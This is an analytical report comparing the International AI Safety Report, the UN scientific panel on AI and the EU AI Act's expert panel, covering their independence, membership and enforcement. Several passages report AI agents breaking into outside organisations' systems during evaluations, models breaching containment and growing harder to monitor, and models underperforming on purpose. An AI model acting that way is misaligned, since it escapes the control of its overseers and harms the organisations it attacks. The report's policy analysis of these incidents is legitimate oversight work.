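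It also disadvantages poorer states. In 2024 Bengio wanted more in the next report on the unequal distribution of AI's benefits. The 2025 edition had a section on the global divide in AI research and development, but the 2026 edition does not. In his foreword to the 2026 edition, India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, writes that for the global South AI safety is closely tied to inclusion and institutional readiness, and that fair access to computing power and data is essential.

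In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) criticizes how the first full report understood safety. Dobbe works in system safety, which studies how machines, operators, managers and rules interact to cause accidents. On this view, examining a model alone cannot establish that it is safe, because the same model may be harmless in one hospital and dangerous in another with fewer staff. The 2025 report mentioned system safety, but Dobbe objects that the executive summary left it out and that the report's remedies were mostly technical. He also asks how the writers chose their list of risks.

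The next edition partly addressed this criticism. It renamed the 2025 chapter "Technical approaches to risk management" to "Risk management", with sections on institutional obstacles and on how societies can withstand and recover from AI-related harm. It lists Dobbe as an informal reviewer. His objection still applies to much of the evidence, because the discussion of weapons and hacking relies mostly on studies that test models in isolation. This is a serious limitation for a country whose hospitals and power grid differ greatly from those in the test designers' countries.

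### One host and one chair

The report depends heavily on the British government. Britain promised to run the secretariat until participating countries agreed on a long-term international home for it, and a year later Britain was still running it. A future British government could lose interest or want more influence over the report.

The main reply is that Britain does not control the text. Bengio wrote that the government had agreed to the scientists' complete independence, and each full edition states that the writers had full discretion. The evidence for this is mostly statements by the people involved. The report's contents offer some support, since it describes the limits of safety testing at length even though Britain runs one of the world's leading testing institutes.

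The chair's power is harder to balance. Bengio chooses the writers and settles the wording, and he also campaigns on the subject. On 23 September 2026 he told the UN Security Council that it faced an "unprecedented threat" from uncontrolled AI and that companies had no convincing technical solutions (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*). A government that thinks these fears are exaggerated might distrust a report he directs.

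The report is more restrained than the speech. The 2026 edition describes expert disagreement about loss of control, a scenario in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is impossible or extremely costly. It says that some experts consider human extinction plausible while others consider such outcomes implausible, and attributes the disagreement to different expectations about AI's future capabilities, behaviour and use. This suggests that the writers and reviewers constrain the chair, or that he constrains himself, but the rules would not stop a less careful successor.

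### Whose evidence, and how old

Bengio and colleagues warn that most tests of AI systems use only English. The report cannot correct this by reviewing more papers if nobody has done the research on other languages.

Wider participation might at least reveal what is missing. The 2026 panel has nominees from Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, and its outside reviewers include the African Centre for Technology Studies and Digital Umuganda, a Rwandan company, but none of the writers lists an institution in Africa, Latin America or South Asia. Most of the world's states were not at Bletchley and have no nominee of their own. The report says that risks may take different forms in different countries, but a government in Bolivia or Laos would have to work out for itself how they differ there.

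The report also goes out of date quickly. Writing on the 2025 edition ended on 5 December 2024. Before publication, OpenAI announced results for o3 that were much better than any earlier model's on several difficult tests, including one that Bengio had until recently thought out of reach. He added a note asking readers to remember that AI had improved since the experts assessed the risks.

The 2026 edition had a similar problem with loss of control. In February it concluded that current systems lacked the capabilities to pose this risk, which it said depended on three conditions: sufficient capabilities, a tendency to use them harmfully, and an environment that allows it. That summer, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss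 of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) described nearly the same three conditions. Bengio, as co-chair, said that all three had come together in a real system.

The two documents do not quite contradict each other, because they define "loss of control" differently. The February report reserves the term for cases in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, whereas the UN panel's brief applies it whenever humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. Under the February definition, an incident that people managed to halt does not count. Bengio heads both bodies, but a ministry that compares their findings still has to check the definitions first. It should also treat the February judgement as out of date, because it was made without knowledge of the most important incident so far.

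### American support and use by governments

The United States declined to support the 2026 edition, as Bengio confirmed when it came out, and is not among the 29 countries listed in it. Saif Khan of the US Commerce Department had been on the panel for the January 2025 report, and a July 2025 list of panel members still included Abby Warren, a lawyer at the same department.

The loss was more political than scientific. Researchers at Stanford, Harvard and Princeton helped to write the report, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft reviewed it. But the US government, which has the most authority over frontier developers, no longer has a nominee who could take the findings to its officials. China still has a nominee, but no Chinese developer is listed among the industry reviewers for 2026, whereas Zhipu was listed in 2025.

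Panel members are supposed to promote the findings at home, and most of the documented use by governments is promotion. British, French, Indian and South Korean ministers have written forewords to versions of the report, and the organisers presented the reports at the summits in Seoul, Paris and India. Australia's industry department has a page that summarises the findings of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and names the country's panel member, Liming Zhu, and the four Australian organisations that contributed. These examples show attention and endorsement, but none identifies a law, budget or purchase that the report changed. Such effects would be difficult to trace anyway, because the report makes no recommendations for governments to adopt or reject.

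## The United Nations scientific panel on AI

The United Nations General Assembly, where all 193 member states have a seat, established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by resolution. The *International AI Safety Report* is based on an agreement among about thirty governments, and Britain runs most of its secretariat. Like the Safety Report's writers, the panel's members review existing research and do not test AI systems, and their findings do not need government approval. The panel published a preliminary report in July 2026, about four months after it first met.

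### What the General Assembly set up

The idea for the panel came from a temporary group of experts that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, convened in 2023. In the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement on digital cooperation, member states committed to creating the panel. They created it on 26 August 2025, when they adopted resolution 79/325 by consensus, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel.

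The UN General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) gives the panel 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity and do not represent their governments or employers. Each year they must produce a summary report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, and they can add briefs on particular themes when they see a need. The reports have to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel may report, for instance, that chatbots give unsafe answers more often in some languages than in others, but it may not advise a government to ban the chatbots.

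The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. The co-chairs brief the General Assembly up to twice a year and hear its views. The resolution gives the panel no power to demand information from companies, so the panel works from what researchers and companies have made available.

Military AI is outside the panel's remit, so a government worried about a hostile neighbour's military use of AI will need another source of evidence. The UN General Assembly's negotiating draft of June 2025 mentioned the non-military domain only when it described the Global Digital Compact. By July the draft limited the panel's own activities to that domain, and the final text kept the limit. The boundary is awkward in practice because a model that helps a criminal design a pathogen could also help an army. The panel lists misuse of chemical and biological technologies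 by non-state actors among the gaps in the evidence, but treats such misuse as outside its mandate where it concerns the military.

### Choosing the members

Anyone could apply between 25 September and 31 October 2025, and more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries did. Newsday reported that the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies reviewed the candidates. Guterres then recommended 40 people. He had to weigh expertise, range of disciplines, geography and gender, and could include no more than two people of the same nationality or affiliation. Governments could nominate candidates, but he only had to give those nominations "due consideration".

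The General Assembly voted on the list as a whole on 12 February 2026. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records 117 votes in favour and two against, from the United States and Paraguay. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to one member, Andrei Neznamov of Russia, because of his ties to Russian institutions, including a senior post at the state-owned bank Sberbank.

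The 40 members hold 37 nationalities, and 19 of them are women. At their first meeting, on 3 March, they elected Yoshua Bengio, who also chairs the Safety Report, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021. Most of the others are computer scientists, but the panel also has a philosopher, a physician and an expert on children's rights.

As with the IPCC's authors, the panel's geographic balance depends on whether one counts nationalities or workplaces. The biographies on the United Nations' *Panel Members* page show that eight members come from African countries, but four of those eight are professors at universities in Luxembourg, Switzerland, Canada and the United States. Eight of the panel's 40 members have ties to American universities, though only two are American. Still, unlike the Safety Report's writing team, the panel includes people at universities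 in Brazil, Chile, India, South Africa and Uganda.

### The American and Chinese positions

The United States let the resolution pass by consensus in August 2025, but six months later it asked for the vote on the members. According to Newsday, its representative, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel a "significant overreach" of what the UN is entitled and equipped to do, and criticised the selection of members as "non-transparent". She said that the United States would "not cede authority over AI" to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and would work with like-minded countries instead. In the American view, the UN should concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid.

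The argument about authority applies better to a future regulator than to this panel, which cannot bind anyone. The Trump administration may fear that a shared account of the risks would lead to shared rules, and Guterres does hope it will. The complaint about selection is stronger. The UN has published the criteria and the number of applicants, but its *FAQ* does not explain how the reviewers weighed the criteria or why they chose these 40 people over the other 2,560.

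China voted for the panel. Its representative asked the members to make capacity-building a "core issue" and to reflect the needs of countries at different stages of development. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai welcomed the preliminary report as a step from advocacy to implementation, and described the UN as a way to make discussion more stable and representative, especially for the global South.

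China is also building its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization, tentatively headquartered in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in July 2026, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). Experts at a discussion summarised in the paper noted that no Western country and few African ones had joined, and thought the organisation offered few clear commitments.

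American opposition does more practical harm to the panel than it would to a climate panel, because the US government is best placed to make frontier developers give outside scientists better information. Two American academics remain on the panel, but they serve in a personal capacity and cannot speak for their government.

### Money and staff

The resolution provided no new budget. It asked the Secretary-General to support the panel "within existing resources" and invited voluntary contributions, which the UN must make public. The United Nations report names four donors but does not give the amounts: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private foundation whose wealth comes from the technology industry. Spain also helped lead the negotiations on the resolution and hosted the panel's only in-person working session before the report, in Madrid in April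 2026. Bengio has since asked governments to pay for more such meetings.

Amandeep Singh Gill, who heads the UN's digital office, coordinates the secretariat. Tony Oweke, the former negotiator for developing countries, writes for the Council on Foreign Relations that governments had not wanted that office to be given the secretariat. UN bodies compete for mandates and money, and governments hoped to draw on several of them. The result is a compromise that leans towards the digital office. Nine of the 21 secretariat staff named in the report work there, and the rest come from bodies such as UNESCO, the ITU and the UN human rights office.

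The secretariat does not direct the scientific work, and the UN does not review or approve the findings. The three people who helped to draft and edit the report work at the United Nations University and answer to the panel on the report's content. These arrangements protect the text from direct interference, but a panel that depends on UN staff may still judge UN projects more favourably. The preliminary report calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for continuous dialogue between companies, governments and scientists, and suggests that a global AI fund proposed by Guterres may help poorer countries. Both may be good ideas, but readers would trust these judgements more from people with no connection to the UN.

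### Writing a report in a few months

The UN had planned for the panel to present its first annual report in Geneva in July 2026. The members had so little time that they called the report "preliminary" and left the first full report until 2027. Ressa said at the UN launch on 1 July that they had written the preliminary report in about a month and a half, with figures through May.

Bengio described the method to diplomats on 19 June, at the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). The panel divided the subject into seven domains and set up a working group for each:

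- the science of AI and where it is heading
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture
- the economy
- security, systems and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, personal autonomy and child safety
- management, governance and reliability

Members chose the group that suited their expertise, but could read the drafts and attend the meetings of every group. A smaller editorial team, with at least one volunteer from each group, handled urgent decisions. Finally, each member read the whole text and could refuse to sign off. A refusal would have appeared at the end of the report without blocking it, but nobody refused. The panel mentions no outside review in its account of the process, and wider consultation with external experts is still to come. The Safety Report, by contrast, goes through several rounds of outside comment.

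It is hard to tell how many of the panel's 40 members agree with any one sentence. The disclaimer describes "a broad consensus" and adds that no member has to endorse every point. Bengio told the diplomats that members sometimes kept to points on which a sufficient majority agreed, so a sizeable minority might reject some findings. At the launch, however, Ressa called the contents "the minimum we all agree on", which would mean that all 40 members support each finding.

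Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the panel smoothed over disagreement it has a mandate to document. They want it to set out competing views and adopt calibrated language. The panel's executive summary, for example, warns that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". A member who puts the chance at 1% and one who puts it at 50% could both sign that sentence, so a finance minister deciding how much to spend on the risk would learn little from it.

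Ressa said that because 40 people had to agree on the report, it gives "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". If the report doesn't warn about a risk, a government should therefore not assume that the members consider it small.

### What the preliminary report found

The report finds that companies largely control the safety testing of their own models, and it gives some reasons why outsiders cannot easily correct this. Leading developers have begun to hold back models that exceed certain levels of risk, but they set those levels themselves, and nobody outside the companies verifies that they keep to them. Researchers are developing ways to look inside a model, such as a program that reads its internal activity and predicts whether its answers are honest, but outside evaluators could use such tools on a closed model only if the developer gave them deeper access. Developers also see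 how people use their models, but there is no common standard for sharing that information without exposing users' private data.

Like Dobbe, the panel argues that evaluators should test the whole deployed system, including its tools, users and surroundings. Countries that import AI would therefore need to do some of the testing themselves.

Most studies of AI's economic effects cover advanced economies, large firms and formal jobs. The report compares American data, in which employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI fell by roughly 15% relative to others, with Danish data that show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The panel takes this as evidence that the same technology has different effects under different institutions. That is plausible, but the American figure covers only young workers, so part of the contrast may come from what each study measured.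 Neither result is a safe basis for predictions about a country where most people work informally.

The health examples are more directly useful to a poor state. Machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, has turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". In India, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for a diabetic eye disease and saved thousands from preventable blindness. The screening worked because a network of clinics already existed to treat the patients it identified. A health ministry with no expertise in frontier models could learn from these cases to test a system in the local language and check that patients can get follow-up care.

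The panel could not say with confidence whether AI's productivity gains on individual tasks will add up to faster economic growth, how AI will affect employment overall, or how much it helps non-state groups to develop biological weapons. There is no standard way to measure AI's environmental impact. More than 40 types of governance instrument exist, from binding laws to voluntary commitments, but there is little evidence of how well they work. Many ministries would rank these questions among their most important. Officials who have to act anyway at least learn that other governments cannot find the answers in the published research either.

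UN officials have made stronger claims about the report. In the United Nations (2026) press release, Gill said its findings on AI's unequal effects were "independently verified". The panel reviewed other people's studies but did not repeat them, so its findings are only as reliable as those studies.

The panel also sometimes prescribed policy. In the chapter on human rights, it describes "the most urgent governance shift required" as regulating the systems that target and amplify persuasive content, not only the content itself. Governments that disagree about regulating online speech will probably notice this advice. The other chapters are mostly more restrained.

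### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

Resolution 79/325 also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of up to two days where governments, companies, researchers and civil society discuss what to do about AI. The panel presents its report there. Scientists are meant to supply the evidence, while governments, with their different values and interests, argue about policy. Bengio said at the launch that people with experience of the IPCC had advised this separation after seeing governments wrangle over the wording of its summaries.

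El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the first Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Governments had five days to read the report beforehand. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report* page has the executive summary in the six official UN languages but the full text only in English and French. A ministry that works in Arabic or Spanish and has two technical staff can hardly have studied the evidence before the meeting.

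The discussions covered AI's opportunities, the gap between rich and poor countries, safety, and human rights. The United States sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, who emphasised adoption and economic growth. The European Union stressed the need for a credible, independent scientific baseline. The consultations before the meeting drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group consulted that ranked capacity-building first, according to Tanner and colleagues. Most other groups put safety first.

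The experts in Tanner and colleagues' discussion gave the meeting mixed reviews. Several thought the report had helped extend the UN's debate from capacity-building to safety, and some saw the meeting as the global South's first real chance to shape AI governance worldwide. Others found the discussion at the meeting abstract. The meeting's effect on policy is still unclear. It may depend on whether the co-chairs of the next Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, can get governments to agree on priorities, as requested in the resolution.

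Many developing countries wanted recommendations from the panel as well as evidence. In June, Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, asked which concrete recommendations the panel was considering on access to technology, and how poorer states might finance it. Bengio answered that the panel makes no recommendations because they would politicise its work. India, by contrast, told the panel to keep strictly to its mandate, avoid prescribing policy and give AI's opportunities as much attention as its risks.

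The same limit frustrated an Al Jazeera correspondent at the launch. In June 2026 the US government had used export controls to make Anthropic switch off two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for 18 days, and the correspondent asked why the panel had not recommended an international body to examine new models before release. Bengio repeated that recommendations were not its role. His position protects the report's credibility with governments that disagree, but it leaves each state to turn the evidence into options. Rich states have advisers who can do this, while some other states have no experts of their own.

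### The dispute over independence

During the negotiations, countries disagreed about how independent the panel should be of governments. Oweke reports that developing countries wanted a "tenuous link" through which governments could guide its administration and governance, as well as a bigger role in nominating experts. Richer countries "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence.

Both sides had good reasons. In the IPCC, even the smallest member state has a seat in the assembly that decides the rules and the budget. The UN panel has no such assembly, so a government that thinks the panel neglects its problems can do little more than tell the co-chairs. But governments have used their powers in the IPCC to delay its reports, and AI changes much faster than the climate. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) had proposed a compromise, a separate advisory council that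 could review the annual report and add footnotes. The resolution includes no such council, so the richer countries largely got what they wanted.

It also left the rules of procedure open. Oweke attributes this to political expediency, since governments could not agree on detailed principles. The members therefore had to decide for themselves how to choose evidence, settle disagreements and handle conflicts of interest. On the day they were appointed, Britain's representative urged them to agree on procedures and publish them. The co-chairs described some of these procedures to diplomats in June, but Tucker and colleagues, writing in July, still found no clear published method for reaching conclusions.

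Governments argued less about independence from the technology industry, which nearly all of them wanted. Yet four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. Girmaw Abebe Tadesse runs a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya, Joëlle Barral leads research at Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel is a research director at Meta, and Silvio Savarese is chief scientist at Salesforce. Neznamov works for Sberbank, which also develops AI models, and one of the Chinese members, Jian Wang, founded Alibaba's cloud business.

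These members bring knowledge that academics often lack, and they cannot outvote the others. But much of the drafting took place in the seven working groups. If the members divided evenly, each group had about six, so one person could have had considerable influence over a chapter. The Safety Report draws on similar knowledge but uses company staff only as reviewers.

All candidates had to disclose financial, professional and personal interests, and members must keep those disclosures up to date. Ressa told the General Assembly that the panel also limits who can attend its meetings and see its documents. Tucker and colleagues point out that the panel has not published members' declarations, so outsiders cannot check how well these safeguards work. They stress that they have no evidence of improper influence. The European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database,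 while the IPCC keeps them confidential but has a standing committee to review them. Tucker and colleagues recommend that the panel publish declarations and also have a committee review them, with rules on when members must step aside. They also want donors to pay into a common pool, so that no government's money supports a particular piece of work.

Some of their other criticisms are less convincing. They argue that the panel relies heavily on evidence from developers or people close to them, citing the estimate of how fast AI's ability to complete long tasks is growing. But that estimate appears to come from METR, a third-party evaluator, although METR needs developers' cooperation for some of its work. They also think the report gives too much prominence to catastrophic risk and too little to existing inequalities. But three of the eight sections in its overview of the evidence concern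 the concentration of AI in a few countries and the disadvantages of the rest. They are right that the panel should explain how it chose its priorities, because without an explanation India can suspect it of focusing too much on risks, and critics in Europe can suspect that it chose the wrong risks.

### What the panel adds to the International AI Safety Report

The Manushya Foundation, a civil society group, considers the panel redundant because UNESCO and the ITU already work on the subject. The overlap with the Safety Report is at least as large. Both review published research, avoid recommendations and lack American government support, and Bengio has a leading role in each. They differ in other ways:

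| | *International AI Safety Report 2026* | UN panel's preliminary report |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | Agreement at the 2023 Bletchley summit | General Assembly resolution |
| Authors | More than 30 writers whom the chair chooses | 40 members whom the General Assembly appoints |
| Final wording | The chair decides | Members seek "broad consensus" |
| Company staff | Comment on drafts | Include members of the panel |
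| Scope | Emerging risks of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts, except military ones |
| Size | 220 pages, 1,451 references | 58 pages, 386 references |

An agency that needs to understand AI-enabled hacking will learn more from the Safety Report, which is longer and has been through more review. A ministry of education, labour or social affairs will learn more from the UN report, which covers children, languages, farming and the conditions under which AI helps people, because the Safety Report has dropped several subjects that concern such ministries.

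The UN panel's greatest advantage is political. Bolivia and Laos have no nominee on the Safety Report's advisory panel, but they can question the UN panel's co-chairs in the General Assembly. Saint Kitts and Nevis, which has fewer than 50,000 people and a citizen on the UN panel, spoke for the 14 member states of the Caribbean Community at the June briefing. This participation makes it harder for other governments to dismiss the report as the work of a few rich countries, though it gives small states no control over the findings.

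Experts quoted by Tanner and colleagues saw international debates converging on the same risks, partly because of the UN panel's report and the Safety Report. But the panel adds less scientifically than a second report might suggest, because it cites the Safety Report as its source for the lack of independent testing, the evidence dilemma and the weakness of current governance. A government that finds these points in both reports should not treat them as two independent confirmations.

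The thematic briefs may prove more distinctive. They let the panel respond between annual reports, as it did with its September 2026 brief on loss of control. In July it was also planning briefs on AI and the environment, child safety, and how well governance instruments work. Oweke cautions that briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than the reports.

The panel's future is also uncertain. Its members' terms run until February 2029, but the General Assembly may decide whether to continue the panel when it reviews the Global Digital Compact in 2027. A government that dislikes the panel's findings cannot change the text, but it can argue during that review that the panel should end. Donors can also stop paying at any time.

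## The European Union's panel of independent experts

The European Union's scientific panel of independent experts advises the European Commission's AI Office, which, unlike the UN panel, can make companies hand over information. Under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, the office supervises companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test models and seek fines. Article 68 of the Act provides for the panel, and Article 90 lets it send the office a formal warning, called a "qualified alert", which the office has to deal with within two weeks.

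### Members and conflicts of interest

The European Commission announced the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026 in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), which sets out the panel's detailed rules, allows no more than 60. Members serve for two years and can be reappointed. If enough qualified people apply, the Commission must select at least one and at most three nationals of each EU country and of each of Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, and these countries' nationals must make up at least four-fifths of the panel.

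The European Commission's list of members includes someone from every EU state. Malta and Cyprus have one member each, while Germany and France have three each. Eleven members come from outside the EU, including from Canada, China, Egypt and Ukraine. One of the Canadians, Yoshua Bengio, is also involved in the UN panel and the *International AI Safety Report*, so a government should not treat agreement among the three as three separate opinions. According to the University of Cambridge, five members, including the chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, belong or used to belong to the same research centre there.

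During their term, members may not work for a provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. The UN panel's members from Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta would be ineligible under this rule. EU panel members must also declare any interest that might reasonably appear to compromise their independence, including relevant circumstances of close relatives. The Commission, unlike the UN panel, publishes these declarations.

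The Irish Council for Civil Liberties had asked for strict scrutiny of candidates, arguing in *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024) that AI companies had invested heavily in universities to influence regulators indirectly. The rules only partly address this. A company's grant to a member's university is not necessarily a contract with the member, and past employment does not disqualify a candidate. Two members, Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, used to work at OpenAI. Former employees know what evidence a developer is likely to hold, and the public declarations at least let critics look for conflicts of interest.

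The panel is less independent of the Commission. The Commission selects the members, appoints the chair on their recommendation and assigns most of the work. The AI Office and the Commission's in-house research service run the secretariat, which must agree to the panel's rules of procedure. But members can start work on an alert without the Commission's permission.

### How a qualified alert works

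The panel's ordinary tasks are to advise on which models pose systemic risks, help develop ways to evaluate them and support national authorities. Fortune (2026) quotes the Commission's examples of systemic risks, which include chemical and biological incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. An alert goes through these steps:

1. The panel must have reason to suspect either that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has the necessary capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. After an alert, the Commission can also designate a model below that threshold.
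2. If the panel needs information from the developer, the member leading the task can ask the AI Office to request it. At least a third of the panel must support this, and the member must show that the work cannot be done without the information. The office can refuse, for example if the request is disproportionate given the need to protect trade secrets.
3. The panel writes the alert. It must name a point of contact at the developer, describe the relevant facts and explain the reasons for concern. The panel can add anything else it considers relevant, including information it gathered itself.
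4. A majority of all members, which means 31 of the 60, must vote for the alert.
5. The AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to act or close the alert. If it asks for more information, the two weeks begin only when it has received the answer. Before acting it must inform the AI Board, on which the member states sit.
6. The Commission can then demand documents and information from the developer. It can also evaluate the model, or appoint independent experts to do so, and ask for access to the model and even its source code. If the evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce it. Where necessary, it can also have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Fines can reach 3% of the company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

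An alert therefore obliges the office to make a decision, but not to act against the developer. The office must give reasons when it refuses the panel's request for information, but the regulation does not require reasons when the office closes an alert, so the public might never learn why it dismissed a warning.

For confidentiality, only the member leading a task and up to two colleagues may see information that the Commission obtains from a company for the panel. If an alert rests on that information, at least 28 of the 31 members needed to pass it would have to trust their colleagues' account. The regulation also provides pay only for tasks that the AI Office has requested, so members who prepare an alert on their own initiative may not be paid for it.

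The Commission's account of the panel's work up to late November 2026 mentions no qualified alert. The office was already questioning the companies behind that summer's most serious incidents, so an alert about them might have added little.

### Experts for national authorities

Each member state has market surveillance authorities, which check that AI systems sold or used in the country comply with the Act. Article 69 lets member states call on the panel's experts for help with enforcement. An authority has to explain to the AI Office why it needs help and why the request is proportionate. The office decides within two weeks, taking into account how busy the experts are and whether all states have effective access to them. If it agrees, the Commission appoints three experts. The office must give reasons for any refusal.

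Member states may have to pay the same rate for an expert as the Commission does. The original Act left the fees to the implementing regulation, which had to consider access for all member states, but the regulation set no fees for them. An amending law of July 2026, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), replaced that provision with the current rule. Malta would pay the same rate as Germany, but under the law states only "may" have to pay, so the Commission could perhaps waive the fee.

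Even at the full rate, borrowing three specialists for one case should cost a small authority much less than employing them permanently. Applying may be harder than paying, because an authority without technical staff may not know what to ask for or how to justify the request. The pool can also only be used to enforce the AI Act, so a health ministry cannot use it for advice on whether to buy a diagnostic system.

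The same amending law may help small administrations more by giving them less to enforce. With some exceptions, such as systems provided by police forces and banks, the AI Office alone now supervises AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. A national authority that suspects such a company of breaking the rules can ask the office to investigate, and the office has up to four months to say whether it will use its powers. The authority doesn't need its own laboratory or a budget for experts, but it has to accept the office's priorities.

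The Commission's November account does not mention any request from a national authority either. Requests may come later, because the amending law postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, and national authorities will enforce many of those rules.

Governments outside the EU cannot call on the pool. They can read the panel's opinions, which the secretariat must publish unless doing so would disclose trade secrets, confidential business information or the "strategic interests of the Union". A regulator in Kenya could therefore use the panel's advice on how to test a model, but probably not the evidence about a particular company.

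### One standard of evidence for 27 states

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet their duties under the Act. Independent experts drafted it after consulting companies, governments and civil society. Bengio and Matthias Samwald, both now members of the panel, helped lead work on its safety and security chapter. That chapter applies to models with systemic risk, and evaluations under it should have three qualities.

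A result has internal validity if it is true of the test itself and does not come from a flaw in the method. A score has little internal validity if the answers were in the model's training data or if the test had only five tasks. External validity is how well the result predicts the model's behaviour outside the test, so a test with little of it leaves a wide evaluation gap. An evaluation is reproducible if other people get consistent results using the same data, code and conditions. Testers therefore have to record details such as the number of attempts, which accounted for the difference between the two ministries' scores of 20% and 89% in the earlier example.

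Under the Code, developers should also put as much effort into elicitation as a realistic attacker would, and guard against models that underperform on purpose. They should have qualified, independent outside evaluators test the model, unless it is as safe as, or safer than, one they have already assessed, or they looked early for suitable evaluators and found none. The last exception could weaken the requirement, because few organisations can test a frontier model for biological or cyber risks. The AI Office has held a workshop on what should count as qualified and independent, and published a report on it, the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

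Signing the Code is voluntary, but the Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them using state-of-the-art methods. Developers that do not sign must show in some other way that they comply. Meta declined to sign in 2025, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed.

The Code makes evidence more comparable across the EU's 27 member states. The AI Office can ask every signatory the same questions about its methods, and no national authority has to invent its own standard. But the Code does not prescribe common tests, so two developers could both follow it, choose different hacking tasks and report scores that nobody can rank. It helps readers judge how far to trust each result, but not which model is more dangerous.

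### The first enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*).

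By then OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic had disclosed that its models had hacked three other organisations during security tests. Officials quoted by Euronext said both companies had told the Commission before the incidents became public. The AI Office later judged the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient and sent them requests for information, according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

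The panel held a special meeting on 9 October with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, and then contributed questions to the Commission's requests to companies. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the companies had to report every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed as a result. Asking for *every* case is especially useful because outsiders otherwise know only about the incidents that companies or victims disclose. Uuk (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

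In early December the office was still assessing the replies. Formal investigations could open that month, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) asks whether it applies to models that escape during testing. It may not, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. That exception is harder to invoke for a product already on sale, and one of the OpenAI models involved was Sol, the company's flagship. Farrell argues, in an analysis summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*, that the Act covers risks from a model's hacking skills throughout its life, including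 the first phase of training. On this reading, the office has grounds for some oversight if the developer plans to offer the model in the EU. Virkkunen considers the existing rules adequate for rogue agents, as The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026) reports. A court may eventually have to decide, and if it sides with the companies, the panel's alerts could have little force against models that developers use only internally.

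Other critics accept that the office has the power but doubt it can use it. The unit responsible for evaluations had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). In an open letter in November, three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, complained that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify, for example, how much computing power a company used and what its evaluations found. Farrell recommends combining the EU's legal powers with technical expertise like that of Britain's AI Security Institute, which published tests of the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos model within six days. The institute had no power to demand access and relied on the company's goodwill.

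The Commission has partly responded by hiring contractors. The Irish Times (2026) reported in March that they included METR, which was to help regulators recognise models that might evade human oversight. The panel adds 60 experts, but they have other jobs and work on particular tasks. The July amendment also promises the AI Office "adequate resources", subject to the EU's normal budget procedure, so it still has to compete for the money each year.

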